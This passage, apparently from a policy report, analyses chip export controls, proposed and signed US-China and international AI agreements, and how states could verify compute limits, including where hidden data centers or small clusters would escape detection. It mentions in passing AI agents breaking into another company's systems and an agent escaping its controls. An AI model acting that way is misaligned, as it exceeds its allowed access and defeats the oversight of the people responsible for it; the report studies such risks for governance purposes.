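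Critics can reply that Chinese models are still only three to eight months behind after four years of controls, which is a strong objection to anyone who expected the controls to stop China from building capable models. But test scores measure the best model a country has, not how many copies it can run. China has 1.12 million chips and the rest of the world has 19 million, so if the chips were equally good, China could run roughly one copy for every 17 elsewhere. This difference would matter much more once AI agents did most AI research, because a developer with more chips could run more agents at once.

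A lead makes AI safer only if the leader uses it to be more careful. Suppose the controls increase China's lag from six months to nine. Each American company would still have rivals at home, so if OpenAI spent the three extra months on more tests, Anthropic and Google could pass it. A licensing requirement that applied to all of them could turn the lead into time for testing, but without one they will probably use much of it to compete with each other. This is a serious gap in the safety case for chip controls, and supporters who also oppose licensing have no good answer to it.

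The Cairo Review argues the opposite, that controls increase the danger. Most advanced AI chips come from Taiwan, which China claims. If Beijing believed that American companies were about to reach AGI with Taiwanese chips, it might act against the island when it otherwise would not. Nobody can quantify that risk, but even a small increase in the chance of war over Taiwan could outweigh the benefit of a few months' lead.

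The United States and China discussed AI incidents in September 2026 while the chip controls were in force. The Cairo Review's 2025 argument that American policy would continue to prevent any international system for AI safety therefore now looks too strong. Xi's request for looser controls suggests that they even gave China something to bargain for.

Belfield would make that bargain explicit by allowing advanced chips only into countries whose AI rules meet an international standard. The offer would appeal to China only if China trusted it to last. American policy on chip exports to China changed direction four times between April 2025 and November 2026, so Chinese officials would have good reason to invest in Huawei whatever the United States promised.

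Chinese self-sufficiency in chips would also make it harder for both countries to use the supply chain to monitor an agreement. Koopmanschap and Barten think that an agreement today could track every new AI chip from the factory to a monitored data center, because nobody could secretly build a factory capable of making frontier chips. Even an openly run Chinese supply chain would make this harder, because inspectors would need access to Chinese factories as well as TSMC's, and China could keep making chips if it left the agreement. China already wanted its own chip industry before the 2022 controls, but the controls gave Chinese companies a much stronger reason to buy Chinese chips.

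## International agreements, signed and proposed

An international agreement can reduce the disadvantage of taking a precaution by getting a rival to take it too. But agreements differ widely in what they require a state to give up. A promise to keep AI under human control requires almost no sacrifice, while a halt to frontier training would close down the main business of several very valuable companies. The table orders agreements by how much they require, with one example of each.

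| What states accept | Example | Who takes part | Who checks | How a party leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared principles | Council of Europe convention on AI | Mainly European states, plus the US, Japan and others | The parties report to a joint conference | About three months' notice |
| Notice of incidents | US-China incident channel | The US and China | Nobody | It stops using the channel |
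| Common tests | Network of national AI safety institutes | The US and its allies | Each institute checks its own work | It stops taking part |
| Limits on particular uses | US-China understanding on military decisions | The US and China | Nobody | It changes its policy |
| Limits on chips | Belfield's Secure Chips Agreement (proposed) | States with approved AI rules | An international agency | It loses its supply of new advanced chips |
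| A halt to further advance | A halt led by the US and China (proposed) | Those two first, then nearly everyone | Both states, and a technical body | It faces the sanctions that outsiders face |

### Shared principles

The Council of Europe, a human rights body with 46 member states, opened the first binding treaty on AI for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the EU, Britain, the United States and Japan, but China took no part. A state that ratifies the treaty must ensure that its public authorities use AI in ways that respect human rights, democracy and the rule of law. It has more freedom over how to deal with private companies, and it need not apply the treaty to national security. The treaty excludes defense altogether, so it would cover a public hospital's use of the March model but not an army's.

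In August 2025 the UN General Assembly created a scientific panel of 40 experts and a yearly Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The panel summarizes research on non-military AI and is not allowed to tell governments what to do. Neither body imposes limits, so there is no compliance to verify and no commitment for a state to withdraw from. Chatham House, a London think tank, warns that because the UN usually decides by consensus, its negotiations drift toward the weakest terms that every state will accept. That is a good reason to doubt that the UN could write a strict treaty, but it matters less for a panel that only describes evidence. Chatham House also argues that states cannot agree on limits while they disagree about the basic risks, and the panel might help with that problem.

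The World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which China launched in July 2026, focuses more on offering members access to technology than on asking them for restraint. Asia Times reports a claim in Chinese state media that the Trump administration sought AI talks in September because it feared China was pulling ahead, particularly after China signed up 28 partner nations, mainly in the Global South. The dates don't fit that explanation well, since Trump and Xi had already agreed in May to hold talks.

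The UK Prime Minister's Office announced in *We need to draw a line in the sand - humans must remain in control of AI* (November 2026) that Andy Burnham would seek a "Manchester Compact" through Britain's 2027 presidency of the G20, a group of large economies. The compact would cover human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. The independent checks would go well beyond anything the United States and China have agreed to, and are probably the part most likely to be dropped in negotiation. Both countries belong to the G20, and the United States has asked the group not to govern AI, according to Stan's *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (2026).

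Burnham also indicated that international principles should come before a British AI bill (Business Quarter, *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation*, December 2026). That order seems backward for rules such as incident reporting, which Britain could adopt without other countries' consent.

### Notice of incidents

American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024. According to Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities*, these talks did not continue under the next American administration. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*, Xiao (2026), deputy director of a security research center at Tsinghua University in Beijing, notes that the two governments then went more than two years without official AI talks.

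After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, the White House's *Fact Sheet* (2026) announced a regular dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI, with the next exchange due by November, and a communication channel for AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026), a bulletin from China's state news agency, reported the same two commitments, which makes it hard for either government to deny later that it agreed. The accounts differ mainly in vocabulary, as the White House reported that both sides had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", while the bulletin used "artificial intelligence".

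Neither account gives much detail. Berkowitz (2026) notes in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that it is unclear which kinds of incident would justify using the channel or what each side would have to tell the other. If OpenAI's agents had broken into a Chinese hosting company instead of Hugging Face, American officials would have had no rule on whether or how soon to call Beijing, or how much to reveal about the model.

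The two governments also seem to want different things from the dialogue. White House science adviser Michael Kratsios wrote that the dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance", as Stan reports. Xi wanted the two countries to prevent misuse of AI together and to learn from each other rather than guard against each other, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *President Xi Jinping Holds Talks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2026). His remark about guarding against each other is partly a complaint about American chip controls.

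An incident channel is still worth having because an AI accident can look like an attack. Tsinghua CISS, the center where Xiao works, warns that rivals who already distrust each other could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. For example, an American company's agent might accidentally enter the control system of a Chinese power grid. The engineers on duty would see only an intrusion from American servers. A call from Washington within the hour would give Beijing a reason to wait before responding.

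An attacker would give the same warning, so Chinese officials would have more reason to believe it if the Americans also did something an attacker would avoid, such as shutting down the agent and handing over its logs. The channel would be much more useful if the two governments agreed in advance what evidence should come with a warning. It would also have to connect to the armed forces. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, states that the two sides agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their militaries, though the Chinese statement was only a page long.

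Godek and Elmgren, in *Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, recommend a standing mechanism that draws on the Military Maritime Consultative Agreement, under which American and Chinese officers have discussed encounters at sea since 1998. They argue that such talks last when officials meet regularly, keep to a narrow subject and get something practical out of them. But a government that sees talks as a favor to the other side can suspend them in a crisis, when they are most useful. China cancelled the maritime talks in August 2022 after Nancy Pelosi, then speaker of the House, visited Taiwan, and they did not resume until 2024.

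### Common tests

Britain's AI Security Institute and its counterparts in other countries cooperate through an international network. Belfield lists ten countries and the EU as founders, including the United States, Britain, Japan and South Korea but not China. The institutes compare methods, and each government decides for itself what to do about the results.

The institutes' budgets are small compared with the spending of the industry they test. In 2023 Britain committed £100 million over two years to its institute. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, or about £100 million every two hours.

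Including China would be easier for some tests than for others. The two countries could share questions that check whether a model refuses to help with a pathogen. Sharing a hacking test is riskier, because its tasks may reveal flaws or methods that the other side doesn't know. A developer could also train its model on the shared questions.

Each country could run an agreed type of test on its own models and share only the findings. The newsletter aisafetychina quotes a Tsinghua scholar who suggests joint or parallel exercises of this sort, along with talks about terminology and evaluation methods. Neither country would have to show the other its model weights. But each would have to trust the other's results, so this would work better for learning about a danger than for proving that a model is safe.

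### Human control of military decisions

At a meeting in Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over the decision to use nuclear weapons. Asia Society describes this as the only concrete AI understanding between the United States and China before the September 2026 summit. Neither country had to concede much, since neither wanted to let a machine launch its missiles.

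An understanding on all military decisions would cover far more, and it is unclear whether Trump and Xi reached one at their talks in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. In China's official account, Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi called on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and keep AI under human control. The account does not mention military decisions. Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reported that Trump warned at the talks that regulation could hamper innovation.

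Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent disclosed the military understanding on CNBC the next day. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). He also ranked this among the main achievements of the trip, according to The News International's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans* (2026). However, the understanding does not appear in any written statement released after the talks, as Voice of America noted in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* (November 2026).

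Bessent's account fits what Xi says in public, so there is little reason to doubt that the leaders said something like it. But officers cannot act on a statement made in a television interview. According to the headline of *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026), neither side has explained how the understanding will work.

A requirement that a person be "involved" in targeting decisions can mean very little. If a planning model proposes 300 targets during an eight-hour shift and one officer must approve each, the officer has 96 seconds per target. The officer is involved in every decision, but the model makes most of them. A useful agreement would have to specify what the person must see, how long the review must take and which decisions it covers. Even then, an outsider could hardly tell from a strike's result whether the officer had read the file.

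### Chips in return for safety rules

Belfield proposes an International AI Agency and a linked Secure Chips Agreement. The agency would be modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites and helps countries with civilian nuclear power. The agreement would be modeled on the Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most states agreed not to acquire nuclear weapons.

The agency would grow out of the network of testing institutes. Its members would first run joint evaluations of frontier models and agree on safeguards at international summits. The agency would then monitor whether countries kept to those safeguards, and eventually try out audits and inspections of data centers. It would also promote research and help members share the benefits of AI, so a country without frontier developers would have a reason to join.

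The chip agreement gives the agency its leverage. A country could import advanced chips only if it passed a law on frontier AI and the agency certified that the law met the standard. Under Belfield's scheme, China could, at least in principle, get the chips by passing a good enough law, whereas no law it passed could exempt it from the American export controls.

The weak point of a chip agreement is that members could withdraw. The Non-Proliferation Treaty lets a member leave with three months' notice. If a chip agreement had the same clause, a state could import chips for five years, give notice and keep them. It would lose only its future supply, unless the chips required continuing authorization to run.

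Belfield also describes a partnership in which the United States, its allies and their companies would train frontier models together in secure facilities. Agreements with adversaries would come last. The partnership would leave fewer competitors within the alliance, but it would be hard to reconcile with a neutral agency, because Chinese officials would have to accept inspections under a system whose leading members were jointly building the most powerful models.

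The plan dates from September 2024 and assumes that progress will keep depending on very large amounts of computing power. Belfield acknowledges that better algorithms, or ways to train one model across many sites, would weaken the plan considerably. Belfield also expects the institutions to take years or decades to build, as the nuclear ones did. The joint evaluations could start soon, but a chip agreement reached in 2040 would be of little use if AI began to improve itself in the next few years.

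### A halt led by Washington and Beijing

The most demanding proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which has long warned that advanced AI could cause human extinction. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft agreement that would halt progress toward superintelligence, meaning AI much smarter than people at every mental task. People could keep using today's models. The halt would last until researchers knew how to build superintelligence safely, which could take decades.

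The draft sorts training runs by the compute they use:

| Total training compute | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10^22 operations | Anyone may train without approval |
| 10^22 to 10^24 operations | The coalition must approve and monitor the run |
| More than 10^24 operations | Prohibited |

The draft would ban training outright above 10^24 operations, a hundredth of the 10^26 at which most American frontier laws start to apply. Training DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10^24 operations and would have been illegal under the draft.

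Owners would also have to keep any group of more than 16 H100 chips, or their equivalent, in a monitored facility. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Running at 40% of peak speed, they would take about five years to reach the banned level, which is why the draft exempts smaller groups. But they could reach the lower threshold in 18 days, so that limit would depend much more on people's honesty.

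Better methods would let developers do more with the compute they were still allowed, so Scher and colleagues would also ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. This ban would be much more intrusive than the limit on chips, because it would make some kinds of mathematics and programming illegal.

An Executive Council would govern the agreement, with the United States and China as its first members. It could admit other states with a lot of power or influence over AI, but would stay small so that it could change the rules quickly. A technical body would coordinate the restrictions and the checks. Both countries could also use their own intelligence services to check on each other and on everyone else. States that stayed outside would face export controls and sanctions, and the coalition could disrupt a dangerous project as a last resort.

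Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would last about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and that a pause by the United States and China alone might last a couple of years. The first estimate fits the gap between American and Chinese models. The second is a guess about countries that have not yet tried very hard to catch up. Scher and colleagues accept that no government is willing to sign such an agreement today, and propose building up to it in stages.

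A slowdown would restrict AI development less than a halt would. In 2025 Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, an AI safety group, used the name "Plan A" for a strong international agreement that would mostly end the race, slow AI development over perhaps ten years and fund far more safety work. (The AI Futures Project also has a proposal called Plan A.) Models would keep improving under an agreement like Greenblatt's, so governments and companies would give up fewer benefits than under a halt and would accept a slowdown more readily. But a slowdown is harder to define. Somebody would have to decide repeatedly whether the next step was safe, and a state could hide forbidden work among the training that the agreement allowed.

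*Pacing the Frontier* (July 2026), a letter from AI company employees, asks for less than either. It calls on the US government to support an international effort to develop tools that could "deliberately pace" automated AI development. Governments would still have to decide whether to use them. This makes the letter easy to sign, but also easy for a government to praise without acting. Its best argument is that reliable tools for slowing AI would take too long to develop if work began only when a government decided it needed them.

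### Objections to the broader agreements

Chatham House doubts that either of the leading countries, the United States and China, wants binding limits. The United States is home to most of the big AI companies and can regulate them itself, so it gains little from a binding treaty. China cannot accept checks that would give outsiders access to confidential weights and training methods. The think tank describes talks on global AI governance as stalled and expects a lasting system to emerge only after a crisis.

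"Standstill" seems too strong a word after the September agreement, but the rest of the objection holds up well, since nothing the two governments have agreed so far limits what either may build. The best reply is that the American argument works only while domestic regulation is enough. If a Chinese open-weight model helped someone release a pathogen in Chicago, no American law could have prevented it. China's narrower objection is to how others would check an agreement, and a method that kept the weights secret might satisfy it.

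Chatham House finds that middle powers care more about getting access to AI than about restraining it. Belfield's proposed agency would offer them an incentive to join. The proposed halt would offer them security and computing power for permitted uses, but its two founding members would make the decisions. That arrangement may prove unstable, because the agreement would rely on chip factories in Taiwan and South Korea and on Dutch chipmaking machines. Governments that can block the supply of chips are unlikely to enforce rules for long if they have no vote on them.

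People who expect great benefits from AI object to a halt mainly because it would forgo those benefits. Suppose a halt lasted 20 years and caused a million deaths a year, mostly by delaying new medical treatments. That would be 20 million deaths, or 0.25% of the world's eight billion people. The halt would still save lives on average if it lowered the chance of human extinction by more than 0.25 percentage points.

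Scher and colleagues argue from a risk of around 10%, far above that, but nobody has a reliable way to estimate the risk. In a 2023 survey they cite, 38% of respondents at leading AI conferences gave at least a 10% chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if someone builds AI that outperforms people at every task, while most gave less. So the case for a halt depends more on whether the danger is real and whether the halt would work than on how good the lost medicines would have been.

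A central authority could also abuse its power. The Executive Council's members would decide which research was too dangerous to allow, and might be tempted to exempt their own intelligence services. Scher and colleagues concede that their agreement would create some openings for authoritarian rule but think the current race creates more. Having two rivals on the council would protect each from the other but do little to protect anyone else. A larger council would help, as would courts that could hear complaints from researchers and companies. Both would slow decisions, which is the draft's stated reason for keeping the council small.

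### Why narrower agreements are easier

Broad agreements fail mainly because each side could gain by cheating, but for some dangers that incentive is absent. A state that let terrorists use its models to make a pathogen would gain no advantage over a more cautious rival, and the disease would reach its own cities too. Each government has good reason to prevent this whatever the other does, so an agreement mostly helps them compare methods and close gaps in their safeguards.

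In Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), R. David Edelman, who takes part in unofficial AI talks between American and Chinese experts, calls this a dialogue based on mutual interest rather than mutual trust. The Tsinghua scholar in aisafetychina reaches a similar conclusion and calls a sweeping framework for cooperation "unrealistic".

The interests of the American and Chinese governments overlap only partly. Both want to keep criminals from using AI to attack hospitals, but they also want to hack each other. They could agree to report an AI agent that escapes its controls, but a ban on using AI for offensive hacking would require them to give up something they value and could easily hide. The Chinese government has its own reasons to want the incident channel. ThePrint quotes Scott Singer of the Carnegie Endowment as saying that Chinese officials worry about whether the United States regulates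 its most advanced models enough.

The next step could be an agreement between the United States and China on models that would help a novice make a biological weapon. Each country would test its own models and withhold the weights of any that failed. American companies already keep their best weights private, while many Chinese companies compete by publishing theirs, so China would give up more. The United States might have to offer something in return, perhaps help with the tests or a license for chips used in medical research. This would be a much smaller agreement than a halt, and the two governments could try it without first deciding who should lead in AI.

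## Verification: how one state could check another

If the United States and China agreed to withhold the weights of any model that would help a novice make a biological weapon, each could check part of the deal by watching what the other's companies published. It would be much harder to check that the other country had tested its models honestly, or that its army had no such model in its own data centers. How hard an agreement is to verify depends a lot on how the two governments word it.

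Inspectors can check the claim that a data center trained no model above the limit. They can count the chips, work out how many operations those chips could have done, and ask the operator to account for them. It is harder to check that a model is used safely, because the two governments may disagree about what is safe, and any harm may happen far from the data center. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) looks for rules that governments can state as measurable properties of models, data and code. For example, a promise of safety could become "every model this company offers to the public scored below 20% on this test". Inspectors could check that, though the test might not measure the danger.

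| Rule on | Example of a checkable claim | What inspectors must find out | What they could most easily miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training | No training run used more than 10^25 operations | What the chips did for several months | Chips that nobody declared |
| Deployment | The company runs only models that passed an agreed test | Which model produced the answers | A few copies running elsewhere |
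| Research | Nobody developed a banned training method | What researchers and AI agents worked on | Small experiments |

Training is easier to check than deployment or weapons because a frontier run occupies thousands of chips for months. Large-scale deployment does too, but a hacker or a military planner might need only a few chips. Baker and colleagues mostly leave small-scale use out of their study, and concede that a frontier model may not have to run at scale to be dangerous. Weapons are even harder to check. In *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025), Harack, Trager and colleagues rate the prospects for verifying rules on AI-enabled weapons as "limited" even after five years of serious effort.

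### Three tasks, and why finding hidden chips fails first

Koopmanschap and Barten divide checking an agreement on AI hardware into three tasks. Inspectors have to make sure that the chips they already monitor comply with the rules, that newly made chips are monitored too, and that no large group of chips stays hidden. The eight sets of proposals they compared focus more on monitored chips than on new or hidden ones.

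If inspectors can't tell what a monitored data center is doing, its operator can cut the power, and if they can't track new chips, the few factories that make them can stop production. Koopmanschap and Barten consider these crude fallbacks technically sufficient today, but they don't assess legal, commercial or sovereignty issues. Those could cause trouble much sooner than technical problems, since neither government would lightly close a chip factory over a dispute about inspections.

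States have no such fallback for hidden chips, because they can't switch off a data center they haven't found. Epoch AI used permits, company documents and satellite images to locate facilities that house 15% of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips. It traced 15.7 million chips, or 78%, to the companies that own them, but knowing the owner doesn't necessarily reveal where the chips are. Epoch AI looked only for large facilities, and intelligence agencies can probably locate more chips. Koopmanschap and Barten still expect about a million chips to remain unaccounted for.

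Satellite images reliably reveal data centers that draw more than about 10 megawatts, enough for roughly 10,000 H100-class chips. A site of that size needs cooling equipment that stands out on an otherwise modest building. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study, whose software found every site in its sample above that level and missed all four below it, so the true limit could be lower.

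The table shows how long sites of different sizes would take to reach two possible limits. One is 10^26 operations, the figure used in most American frontier AI laws, and the other is 10^24, the figure in the halt drafted by Scher and colleagues. The times assume that chips run at 40% of peak speed.

| H100-class chips | Power | Can satellites find it? | Time to reach 10^26 operations | Time to reach 10^24 operations |
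|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Yes | 1 month | 7 hours |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Mostly | 10 months | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Doubtful | 8 years | 1 month |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | No | 80 years | 10 months |

A state cheating on a limit of 10^26 operations would need either a site that satellites can probably find or a very long time to finish the computation. A hundred chips, which fit in a shipping container, would be enough to break a limit of 10^24.

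Better training methods make the problem worse over time. If the compute needed for a given capability falls to a third each year, a capability that takes 10,000 chips today will take about 1,100 in two years and 120 in four. There are also many more small sites to search. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 335 to 1,325 data centers above 10 megawatts worldwide, compared with 10,000 to 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts. Monitoring known chips gets more expensive as the limit falls, but it doesn't fail in the same way, because inspectors track each chip wherever it is.

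All of this assumes that no state is trying to hide. If one is, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out secret sites with 10,000 to 100,000 chips, though they think sites near the upper end would be difficult to conceal.

Tracking every chip made after the agreement began would keep the hidden stock from growing, and that stock would shrink as old chips failed. But better methods would let the remaining chips do more. Baker and colleagues conclude that no agreement is likely to keep a given capability out of reach forever, and that verification should instead provide time to understand new capabilities and use them for defense before they spread.

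### Checking a data center that a state has declared

Suppose China declares a data center with 10,000 H100-class chips. In 30 days, at 40% of their peak speed, those chips can do about 10^25 operations. American inspectors could check what they did in five steps:

1. The operator declares its chips and every large job they ran. For each job it also hands over a cryptographic commitment, a short string of characters calculated from the model, code and data.
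2. Inspectors visit, count the chips, and install seals and cameras so that nobody can swap the equipment unnoticed.
3. Meters record how much power the chips use, and devices on the network cables record what the chips send one another.
4. Inspectors choose parts of the declared jobs at random and rerun them on computers that both countries trust.
5. They test the resulting model for whatever the agreement requires.

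The declaration gives inspectors something to check, but the United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) stresses that self-reporting doesn't replace outside oversight. The commitment, a string calculated from the file, keeps the operator from changing its account later. The string doesn't reveal the file, but anyone who later gets the file can recalculate the string and see whether it matches.

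An inspector in the same room as a computer can learn essentially nothing about its computations without special tools, according to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative.

Power readings let inspectors compare the declared work with the total. If the total is about 10^25 operations and the operator declares 5 × 10^24 for training and 4 × 10^24 for answering customers, about 10^24 are unaccounted for. Some chips may have been idle, which the meters should show because an idle chip draws less power.

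But no such measurement is exact. With an error of 5%, about 5 × 10^23 operations could go undetected every month. They would take almost 17 years to add up to 10^26, but only two months to reach 10^24. The same meters could therefore be adequate for a treaty with a threshold of 10^26 operations but nearly useless for one with a threshold of 10^24.

Inspectors can rerun parts of a training run because the developer saves snapshots of the model along the way. Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between snapshots, and the developer has misreported 50 of them. If inspectors rerun 50 stretches at random, they have about a 93% chance of catching at least one false report, using 5% of the original run's computation. The developer has already committed to every snapshot, so it can't alter the ones the inspectors choose. Together, the commitments and reruns provide a proof of training, which is evidence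 that a particular model came from particular code and data.

Two technical problems remain. Chips can give slightly different results when they repeat the same computation, so inspectors have to tell whether a mismatch comes from this variation or from a false report. A dishonest operator might also design code or data to pass the check, and Baker and colleagues list detecting this as an unsolved research problem.

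Features built into the chips could automate much of this checking. With secure boot, a chip starts only if it has approved system software, which could then keep a signed log. Confidential computing runs an agreed program on encrypted data and signs the result, so each side sees the result but not the other's data. Some recent Nvidia chips already support confidential computing.

Verification features built into chips raise a problem of trust, because China would have to rely on one designed by Nvidia and the United States on one designed by Huawei. Harack and colleagues note that nobody can verify the entire structure of a finished advanced chip without destroying it. Devices attached outside the chip avoid some of this problem because the two countries could build them together in older factories.

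None of these methods would find a data center that China had not declared. To find one, the United States would depend heavily on intelligence and whistleblowers. Rewards could be modeled on those of the US Securities and Exchange Commission, which pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of the penalties it collects and has paid over $2 billion since 2010. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (Scher, 2026) suggests that asylum offers might also need to cover a whistleblower's family.

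### How much is ready

Baker and colleagues group verification methods into six layers: features in the chips, network taps, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews and national intelligence. Each layer is meant to verify an agreement on its own, so one can make up for another's failure. If three layers each had a 50% chance of catching a violation and failed independently, at least one would catch it 87.5% of the time.

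A cheating state will choose the violation that the other side is least likely to detect. A 95% chance of exposing a false declaration offers little reassurance if the chance of finding a secret data center is 20%.

| Method | Readiness | What it might expose |
|---|---|---|
| Whistleblowers and interviews | Could start with little preparation | Whatever the person knows |
| National intelligence | In use | Whatever the spies find, with or without consent |
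| Power meters and other sensors | Can fit existing chips, but the analysis needs research | The scale and timing of the work |
| Network taps | Can fit existing chips, but need research and trials | Potentially models and data, unless the device releases only a verdict |
| Existing chip features | On some recent chips, at limited scale | Very little if they are secure, and a great deal if they aren't |
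| New chip features | Several years away | The same |

Harack and colleagues judged in July 2025 that states could not yet verify compliance with rules on data center computing, but could after five years of serious effort. They think devices outside the chips might take only several months to design, build and install. New features inside chips would take years, partly because old chips would stay in service.

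The estimate of several months seems optimistic for a whole country's data centers. Harack and colleagues themselves do not settle how costly or difficult it would be to deploy network devices at scale, and Baker and colleagues expect that states could get around both kinds of hardware check until research has advanced substantially. If the two governments started in 2027 and needed the full five years, the system would be ready in 2032. Until then, they could make up for some of the missing technology by giving inspectors more access, for example by stationing them permanently at large data centers, but this would put more secrets at risk.

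### Rules on research

The draft halt would also restrict research, which is much harder to monitor than training. Scher cites a study that found developers had worked out about half of the new methods in two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3, with fewer than eight H100-class chips. A good deal of banned research could therefore fit within the draft's exemption for groups of up to 16 such chips.

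A method that works in a small experiment often fails at a larger scale. Researchers would eventually need a big cluster to test it, and most big clusters would be monitored. Scher therefore particularly values reviewing the code of large training runs for undeclared methods. A secret team might still discover a new method, but it would struggle to use the method without exposing it.

Scher catalogs 28 possible measures in four groups:

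- Eight are aimed at secret projects. They include whistleblowers, interviews, international search warrants and sting operations.
- Twelve apply to organizations that are known to do sensitive work, such as resident auditors, automated code review and registration of research plans.
- Five check what declared chips are doing, for example by scanning conversations with AI models for banned research.
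- Three try to keep dangerous models and methods from spreading.

The measures differ greatly in quality. Whistleblower programs and signed statements from several employees could start soon, though Scher concedes that signed statements would do nothing against a highly competent cheat. The list also includes lie detectors, though scientists have not established that they work for screening. International inspections have a precedent in the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets a member demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory. No member has used that right, so it is hard to know how well it would work in a real dispute.

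Scher estimates that tens of thousands of researchers matter to frontier development, a fairly small number to watch for now. If AI systems take over most of the research, inspectors would instead have to look for copies of a model, which need no salaries, offices or travel. Monitoring AI systems raises fewer privacy objections than monitoring people, but a secret project would need only chips and a capable model. Scher considers secret data centers the hardest problem, and AI-run research would make them more dangerous.

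Research rules are also the most open to abuse. A government that is allowed to read scientists' code, track their work devices and approve their papers could use the same powers against critics.

### What an inspection gives away

A state may refuse inspections even if it has nothing illegal to hide. Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue in *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* that inspections under an arms deal must reveal enough to deter cheating, but not so much that they help the inspecting state win a conflict.

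Their model gives a formula for deterring cheating. Leaving out a small discount for delay, a state keeps to the deal if

(s + d(1 − s)) × V ≥ s × G − k

Here, s is the chance that secret arming succeeds in a given period, and d is the chance that the other side detects an attempt that hasn't yet succeeded. V is the value the deal creates by avoiding an arms race or war. G is how much better off the cheat would be with the new weapons than under punishment, and k is the cost of trying. The left side is the cheat's expected loss when the deal collapses, and the right side is its expected gain.

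If cheating has a 10% chance of success and a cost of 1 unit in each period, and the deal is worth 10 units, the chance of detection needed to deter cheating depends on the value of the new weapons. If they are worth 40 units to the cheat, the other side needs at least a 22% chance of detection in each period. If they are worth 60, it needs at least 44%. Above 110, even certain detection isn't enough, because the cheat might succeed before anyone can respond. An agreement on AI would face that problem if a secret advance could be decisive within one period.

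More inspections raise the chance of detecting violations, but they may also show the inspecting state where to strike or whom to recruit. If they reveal too much, that state might gain more by breaking the agreement and attacking than by keeping to it. For some rivals, any inspections thorough enough to detect violations would also reveal too much to be safe.

Coe and Vaynman find this problem in three periods that account for almost 40% of the world's arming over two centuries:

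- After the Gulf War, Iraq obstructed the most intrusive weapons inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. The inspections therefore never reassured the world that Iraq had ended its weapons programs, which contributed to the 2003 war.
- Between the world wars, France wanted inspections to make sure Germany stayed weaker, while Britain feared that inspectors would discover its own weaknesses. The most successful agreement covered only large warships, which spies could count without inspections.
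- During the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union mostly limited weapons that each could monitor on its own. They accepted inspections only in the rare cases where they thought inspections would give little away.

AI makes some verification problems worse. A data center can hold model weights worth billions of dollars, the code that produced them and millions of users' private data. It may also serve both a hospital and an army. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes the general dilemma of states that want to limit a technology's military uses without losing its civilian ones. Inspectors who check the army's computing jobs might learn its plans, but if the agreement exempts those jobs, a state can hide forbidden work among them.

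Harack and colleagues advise states to build AI facilities away from other sensitive sites, to reduce the risk that an inspector who comes to count chips also sees new missiles.

### Which methods reveal least

Observation from outside is the verification method that reveals the least beyond what a state already shows. Each country can photograph the other's large data centers and test any model whose weights the other's companies publish. But satellite images don't show whether a data center spent the past month training a new model or running existing ones for customers.

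Counting chips and measuring total power reveal somewhat more, including how fast a country is expanding its computing capacity and where its data centers are. A rival could use the locations to choose targets. Baker and colleagues point out that the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were, so sharing data center locations may be tolerable.

Inspectors can use digital tests to examine a model while releasing very little information about it. Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data center that both countries would build and guard, and whose contents neither could read. A developer would send in its encrypted model, the inspecting state would send in its encrypted test, and only the verdict would come out. A thousand pass-or-fail answers fit in 125 bytes, so neither side could use them to steal a model's weights.

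Trusting the neutral data center is the hard part. The inspecting state would want to keep its questions secret, so the developer would need assurance that those questions extract only a verdict. Each would also have to believe that the other's best hackers can't break in.

Verification methods that rely on human inspectors expose the most secrets, because nobody can erase what an inspector remembers. Interviews and resident auditors are among the methods governments could use soonest, so an early agreement would either expose more secrets or provide weaker assurance than one built on mature technology.

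How intrusive verification must be depends on the rule. Checking a cap on training compute requires chip counts, power readings and some reruns of the training. Checking a rule against dangerous biological skills requires testing the model, and checking a rule on research requires access to scientists' code and perhaps their conversations. This is a good reason to start with a high cap on training compute, even though compute is only a rough measure of danger.

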